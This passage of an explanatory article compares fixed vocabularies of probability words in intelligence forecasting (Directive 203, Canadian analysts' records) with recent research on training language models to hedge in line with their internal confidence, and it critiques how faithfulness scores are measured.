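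The position of the boundaries also matters. If probabilities were spread evenly, Directive 203 would do worse than seven equal categories, because its ranges for "likely" and "unlikely" are wide. It did better in the tournament because many forecasts were close to 0 or 100%, where its ranges are narrow. About 19% were exactly 0 or 100%. If most claims in a subject are nearly certain, the list of words for that subject should therefore have several near the top of the scale.

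The study may understate how much accuracy is lost by using words, because it assumes that every reader takes "likely" to mean the midpoint of its range. Real readers add errors, as the experiments on Directive 203 show. On the other hand, the forecasts covered an average of only 76 days and came from volunteers who had entered numbers from the start. Friedman and colleagues make a strong case against vague phrases and for letting the best forecasters use numbers. Their results suggest that an average forecaster loses very little accuracy by following Directive 203 if the reader knows the ranges.

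### How much seven words can carry

Information theory limits how much a word from a fixed list can convey. If a writer uses *k* words equally often, each has a probability of 1/*k* and a surprise of log₂ *k* bits. This is the maximum entropy of the word choice, and a word can't convey more information about anything than that entropy. NATO's five words can therefore carry at most 2.3 bits each, the seven in Directive 203 at most 2.8, and whole percentages from 0 to 100 at most 6.7.

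A writer reaches this limit only if they use all the words equally often and their beliefs fully determine each choice. Suppose an analyst with seven words uses "likely" in 94% of forecasts and each of the others in 1%. The analyst's choice of word then conveys at most 0.48 bits per forecast on average, even if the analyst complies fully with the directive.

A hedge can carry at most one bit about whether a claim is true, however many hedges the writer can choose from. A writer who knew all the answers would need only two words, one for true claims and one for false ones. Longer lists are useful because writers are unsure to different degrees. How much writers know usually limits the information in their hedges more than their choice of words does, since even an analyst who nearly always writes "likely" could convey up to 0.48 bits, about 20 times what the hedges carried in Sadi and colleagues'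 study of language models.

A fixed vocabulary can align what the writer means with what the reader understands, but it can't ensure that the writer's words distinguish true claims from false ones. ODNI instructs analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, but analysts need knowledge as well as courage to do this.

### Canadian analysts who chose the right words

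Some intelligence analysts do have that knowledge. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts wrote each forecast in words and, in internal drafts, added a number from a nine-point scale running from 0 to 10. Policymakers saw only the words. One forecast called it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months.

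Outside experts recorded what happened. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.94, and 94% of them were on the correct side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, which splits as follows:

0.074 = 0.016 (reliability) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.240 (uncertainty)

The resolution is 76% of the uncertainty, so the analysts' choice of probability accounted for about three quarters of the variation in outcomes. By the same measure, the hedges in Sadi and colleagues' study accounted for about 3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the analysts could choose what to forecast and had a nine-level scale, while many of the models' questions were designed to be difficult. But they show how much information a short scale can carry when the person using it knows the subject.

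The analysts' main fault was too much caution. Events they thought probable happened more often than they had forecast, and events they thought improbable happened less often. This underconfidence was greater on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, which fits the idea that analysts hedge more when a mistake would bring more blame. Still, they made few forecasts between 40 and 60%, the range where a cautious analyst could most easily have avoided committing to an answer.

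Caution of this kind is easy to correct because it leaves the forecasts in the right order. When Mandel and Barnes moved every forecast except 0, 5 and 10 one step outwards, so that 7.5 out of 10 became 9 and 9 became 10, the typical gap between forecast and outcome fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They advise other organisations to study their own records before copying this adjustment. The adjustment also turns a 90% chance into a certainty, and policymakers who had already learned to allow for the analysts' caution would correct for it a second time.

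The result may not be typical. The researchers left out about 16% of forecasts because words such as "could" and "might" were too vague to convert to a number. About a fifth of the rest had no clear outcome. Counting the vague forecasts as 50% raised the Brier score only to 0.097, which is still good. Mandel and Barnes contrast their result with an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, in which the best political experts' forecasts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned in a published reply, *Judging political judgment*, that this might be an "apple-orange" comparison.

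A larger study suggests that the analysts' words alone carry much of the same information. For *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts and translated the verbal probabilities into numbers themselves. They couldn't translate 44% of the forecasts. The other 2,013 were again well calibrated and good at separating what happened from what didn't, though still underconfident.

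Neither study shows that a fixed scale made the analysts better, because neither had a similar team without one for comparison. The scale may have helped indirectly. Wintle and colleagues report that Barnes, who promoted the numbers in the Canadian unit, met resistance at first, but that analysts got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their own judgments. A fixed scale also lets an organisation count how often its "likely" forecasts come true and show analysts the results.

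## Training models to use uncertainty words consistently

Publishing a list of probability words is easy, but a language model still has to choose the right word for each answer. Most attempts to teach models this follow the same recipe:

1. Estimate the model's confidence in an answer, for example by asking the question several times.
2. Look up the phrase that matches this confidence.
3. Put the phrase into the answer, and train the model on many such answers.

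Suppose we ask a model ten times who directed a film, and one of its answers is Woody Allen. If seven of the other nine answers agree, the model's confidence is 7/9, or 78%, which a table of phrases might list as "quite likely". The training example is then "It is quite likely that Woody Allen directed the film." After training on thousands of these examples, the model should add a suitable phrase to a single answer, without generating the other nine.

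In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans taught GPT-3 to follow each answer with a phrase such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence". The model stayed moderately well calibrated when the type of question changed. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues used simulated readers to train a model to write longer texts, and these improved the calibration of real people's forecasts.

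### Choosing a target and a table

Developers can train a model's uncertainty words to match either correctness or internal confidence. Training for correctness requires questions with known answers. Training for internal confidence requires only the model's own answers, but if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it will be trained to express certainty in that answer.

Developers have to decide how many phrases to use and whose reading of them to follow. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses prompt instructions instead of training. One version assigns numbers to 17 phrases, including 0.676 for "probable" and 0.687 for "probably", a difference readers are unlikely to notice. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the confidence a model expresses may reflect a learned communication style instead of what it knows. A prompt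 can easily change that style without making the expressed confidence a better guide to what the model knows.

The numbers in the table can come from human readers or from other models. Models are cheaper, but Petridis and colleagues found that models gave most words higher numbers than people did. If models put "likely" at 75% and people put it at 70%, a system that uses the models' numbers will say "likely" when it is 75% confident, and people will think it is slightly less confident than it is.

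### Nine phrases and 5,654 questions

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe, which they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), to three open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, and compared each answer with the other nine. Their table of nine uncertainty phrases, based on a review of how people read such phrases, runs from "impossible" (up to 10%) to "certain" (above 90%).

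In one version, a second model worked the uncertainty phrase into the sentence. In the other, a template added a short sentence such as "It is likely." at the end. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training a model took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

The training labels are rough because each is based on only nine comparisons. If a model gives an answer 75% of the time, the right phrase in the table is "quite likely". Because of chance variation, only about 30% of the examples with that answer would be labeled "quite likely", while 35% would be labeled "likely" and 23% "very likely".

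The researchers used a faithfulness score that Yona and colleagues introduced in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). Each answer's score is 1 minus the gap between how sure the wording sounds and the model's internal confidence. The researchers averaged the scores within ten equal bands of internal confidence and then across the bands, so that common levels of confidence didn't dominate. GPT-5 judged how sure the wording sounded, and its ratings closely followed the researchers' own on 100 sampled answers (a rank correlation of 0.92).

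| Faithfulness on PopQA | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT, phrase inside the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| FUT, phrase at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Simply asking models to hedge helped little. With the uncertainty phrase inside the sentence, the largest model scored nearly as well on two other sets of factual questions (0.76 and 0.77). The share of questions it answered correctly fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

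### How blanket hedging can score 0.75

Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence. This is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but a model that called every answer an even chance would score 0.75 with hedges that carry no information. If answers are spread evenly across the confidence bands, 50% is on average 25 points away from the model's internal confidence. Most of the rise from 0.52 to 0.78 could therefore, in principle, come from a more doubtful tone.

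FUT did more than change the tone. The largest model used all nine phrases, and if it had assigned the same mix at random, it would have scored about 0.63. It scored 0.78, so its choice of phrase depended on its internal confidence.

It is less clear how much the phrases help a reader. The same model called 34% of its PopQA answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". A user who asks who directed a film might be told it is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed it. This means only that the model rarely repeated his name, and "I don't know" would be clearer. The researchers scored the phrases only against internal confidence, so the results don't show how often "likely" answers were right. They also didn't test the answers on human readers.

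### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Another weakness of training by imitation is that it treats "likely" as no closer than "impossible" when the right phrase is "quite likely". Reinforcement learning can avoid this by giving smaller errors better scores.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, first trained models to put a number from 0 to 1 after each sentence. For each training question, the model wrote 32 answers, which also served to estimate its internal confidence. If *c* is the stated number and *g* the internal confidence, the main reward for a sentence is:

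1 − (*c* − *g*)²

Answers received smaller rewards for being correct, for stating confidence that matched their correctness, and for using the right format. Training then favoured answers with higher rewards than the average for their question.

The new element was a reward for self-knowledge, or metacognition. The model also had to estimate how well its stated numbers matched its internal confidence. The researchers compared this estimate with the share of sentences in which the two were within 0.10 of each other:

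*Z* = 1 − (estimated match − actual match)²

If an answer's main reward was above average, they multiplied the excess by 1 + *Z*. For example, if three of an answer's four sentences matched, the actual figure was 0.75, so an estimate of 0.55 would multiply the excess by 1.96 and an estimate of 0.05 would multiply it by 1.51. Training therefore favoured the above-average answers that the model had judged more accurately.

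In a second stage, another model replaced the numbers with words. It received a description of the audience and 20 hedges that people had rated close to the stated number. Some of the ratings came from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). Changing this stage does not require repeating the expensive training.

The table gives average faithfulness across ten sets of questions, using a revised score that covers only the range of confidence each model shows.

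| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, numbers | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With metacognitive feedback, words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61 when prompted to hedge precisely. Liu and colleagues also report the original score, on which a model that always uses the same wording can reach only about 0.75. Their models' verbal hedges averaged 0.84 and 0.83 on it, so the wording must have followed internal confidence. FUT, the MetaFaith prompt and the Gemini and GPT models all scored below 0.75. A model that called everything an even chance would have scored higher, which is a reason to doubt that the score ranks their hedges by usefulness.

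The largest reported improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning was 63%, for Qwen, whose score rose from 0.51 to 0.83. Llama's score rose by 9%. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning often produced gibberish, so part of the gain may come from avoiding malformed answers.

### Were the tasks new?

Liu and colleagues used only PopQA for the reinforcement learning, but their models did about as well on mathematics and science questions. When they trained on mathematics or on spotting false answers instead, the average was still 0.80 or 0.81.

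But the ten sets of questions weren't entirely new to the models. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers taught each model the answer format with 200 questions from every set, and labelled each sentence with the model's internal confidence. Without this step, Qwen's average was only 0.69, while Llama's fell slightly. The step also taught the format, so it isn't clear how much Qwen learned from it about its confidence on each kind of question. A fairer test would leave some sets out of both stages.

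The paper attributes FUT's lower score to poor performance on tasks unlike its training questions, but the paper's figures give little support for this. With FUT, Llama scored 0.69 on PopQA and between 0.63 and 0.70 on the other nine sets. Qwen scored lower on PopQA (0.57) than on most of the others.

### Faithful to a poor estimate

Even when a model's wording perfectly matches its internal confidence, the wording is only as informative as that confidence. Liu and colleagues used the Brier score, where lower is better, to measure how well internal confidence predicted correctness. Training lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama.

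The trained Llama answered 41% of the questions correctly. A reader who gave every answer a 41% chance of being right would have a Brier score of 0.24, slightly better than that of a reader who took Llama's internal confidence at face value. That confidence could still help to rank the answers. Qwen was right 57% of the time, and giving each of its answers a 57% chance would score 0.245, which is worse than the score of Qwen's own confidence.

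The study doesn't report how often answers with particular hedges were right. Its results are good evidence that training can make a model's words follow its internal confidence, but only indirect evidence that readers can use those words to find errors.

### Varied hedges or the same word every time

To evaluate the wording, Liu and colleagues asked three graduate students who work with language models to compare sets of answers from the new method and from FUT in 120 cases. Counting each tie as half a win, the new method won 98% of the comparisons for diversity, 98% for naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to the context.

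The judges had instructions to favour varied hedges and mark down repeated phrases. The prompt for the rewriting model also banned repetition, so the method's win on diversity is unsurprising. The judges didn't estimate the probability that each answer was right, so the study doesn't show whether varied hedges are easier to interpret.

The judges considered FUT's repetition of "it is quite likely that" a fault, but a fixed vocabulary, the kind Kent wanted, requires the same word for the same probability every time.

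Varied uncertainty words make longer texts more pleasant to read. They also let a chatbot sound casual with a student and formal with a scientist. If readers stop paying attention to a repeated hedge, variety might help keep their attention, though none of these studies tested this.

Readers can learn what a phrase means if it is used consistently. One answer from the new method ends "I could easily be wrong", and another "I wouldn't stake much on that". Both sound natural, but few readers could tell which is the stronger warning. The method chooses hedges from bands only five percentage points wide, based on average ratings, but individual readers often differ by far more.

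Consistency also makes a model easier to check. Estimating a phrase's accuracy to within roughly 10 percentage points takes about 100 graded answers. Checking nine phrases would take about 900 answers, while checking 20 hedges in each of 20 bands would take about 40,000. A developer could pool the hedges in each band, but would then have to assume that they are equally reliable.

Neither study directly measured whether varied hedges are harder for readers to understand. Eikema and colleagues trained a model on two word lists that alternated at random, and its faithfulness was 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the original list. But that score came from a judge that can interpret both lists, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary reader would find them confusing. In Liu and colleagues' study, offering the rewriting model five hedges per band instead of 20 lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.77. They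 didn't test a single fixed phrase per band.

Limiting a model to about seven uncertainty phrases should reduce accuracy only slightly, as it did for the average forecaster in the Good Judgment Project. Consistency and varied style are also partly compatible, because a model can vary the rest of the sentence while keeping "likely" for the same range of probabilities. Consistency seems more important than style in medical or legal answers, where a misreading could be harmful.

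### Correcting the words afterwards

A developer can also leave the model alone and edit its answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, fit a simple correction to questions with known answers. If *μ* is the original confidence, the corrected value *μ*′ is:

log(*μ*′/(1 − *μ*′)) = *w* × log(*μ*/(1 − *μ*)) + *b*

The numbers *w* and *b* are chosen so that *μ*′ matches how often the answers are right. The system then finds five hedges with a similar strength, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer.

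If *w* is positive, this correction can't change the order of the answers by confidence. It can make an overconfident model sound less sure, but it can't make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If *w* is close to zero, every answer gets nearly the same confidence, which can produce good calibration but almost no resolution.

The system can still add information if the original confidence comes from a better source than the model's wording. Repeated sampling worked best across five open-weight models and three sets of questions. It reduced calibration error by 45 to 59% when the correction came from the same set of questions and by 30 to 62% when it came from a different one. But it needs 20 answers to every question, while a model trained with FUT needs only one. Three small language models judged the wording, so the study doesn't show how people would respond.

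In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) propose changing how often a speaker uses each phrase, for example by replacing 30% of a model's uses of "likely" with "maybe". The replacements are random, so they can correct overconfidence but can't make the hedges more informative.

### Printing a number or publishing the record

Showing a number beside the word may be simpler still. In the experiments on official word lists, readers understood a word much better when its range followed in brackets. Liu and colleagues' models already produce a number before the second stage, so a chatbot could write "likely (about 70%)" with almost no extra computation. This would remove most of the doubt about what "likely" means and leave the rest of the sentence free to vary. But if the number comes from internal confidence, the chatbot should say so, because readers will take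 70% to be the chance that the answer is right.

Developers could address this by publishing how often a model's claims turn out to be right when it uses each phrase. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* presents VOCAL, which fits similar scores to a model's existing phrases without retraining it. Models use the same word at different levels of confidence in different subjects, so a developer would need separate figures for, say, medicine and history.

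Training and publication could work well together. A model that keeps to a few phrases is easier to check, and its record on new questions would show whether the training had made those phrases informative. The developer would need to repeat the check after each update, because the new model might be right more or less often when it uses the same phrase.
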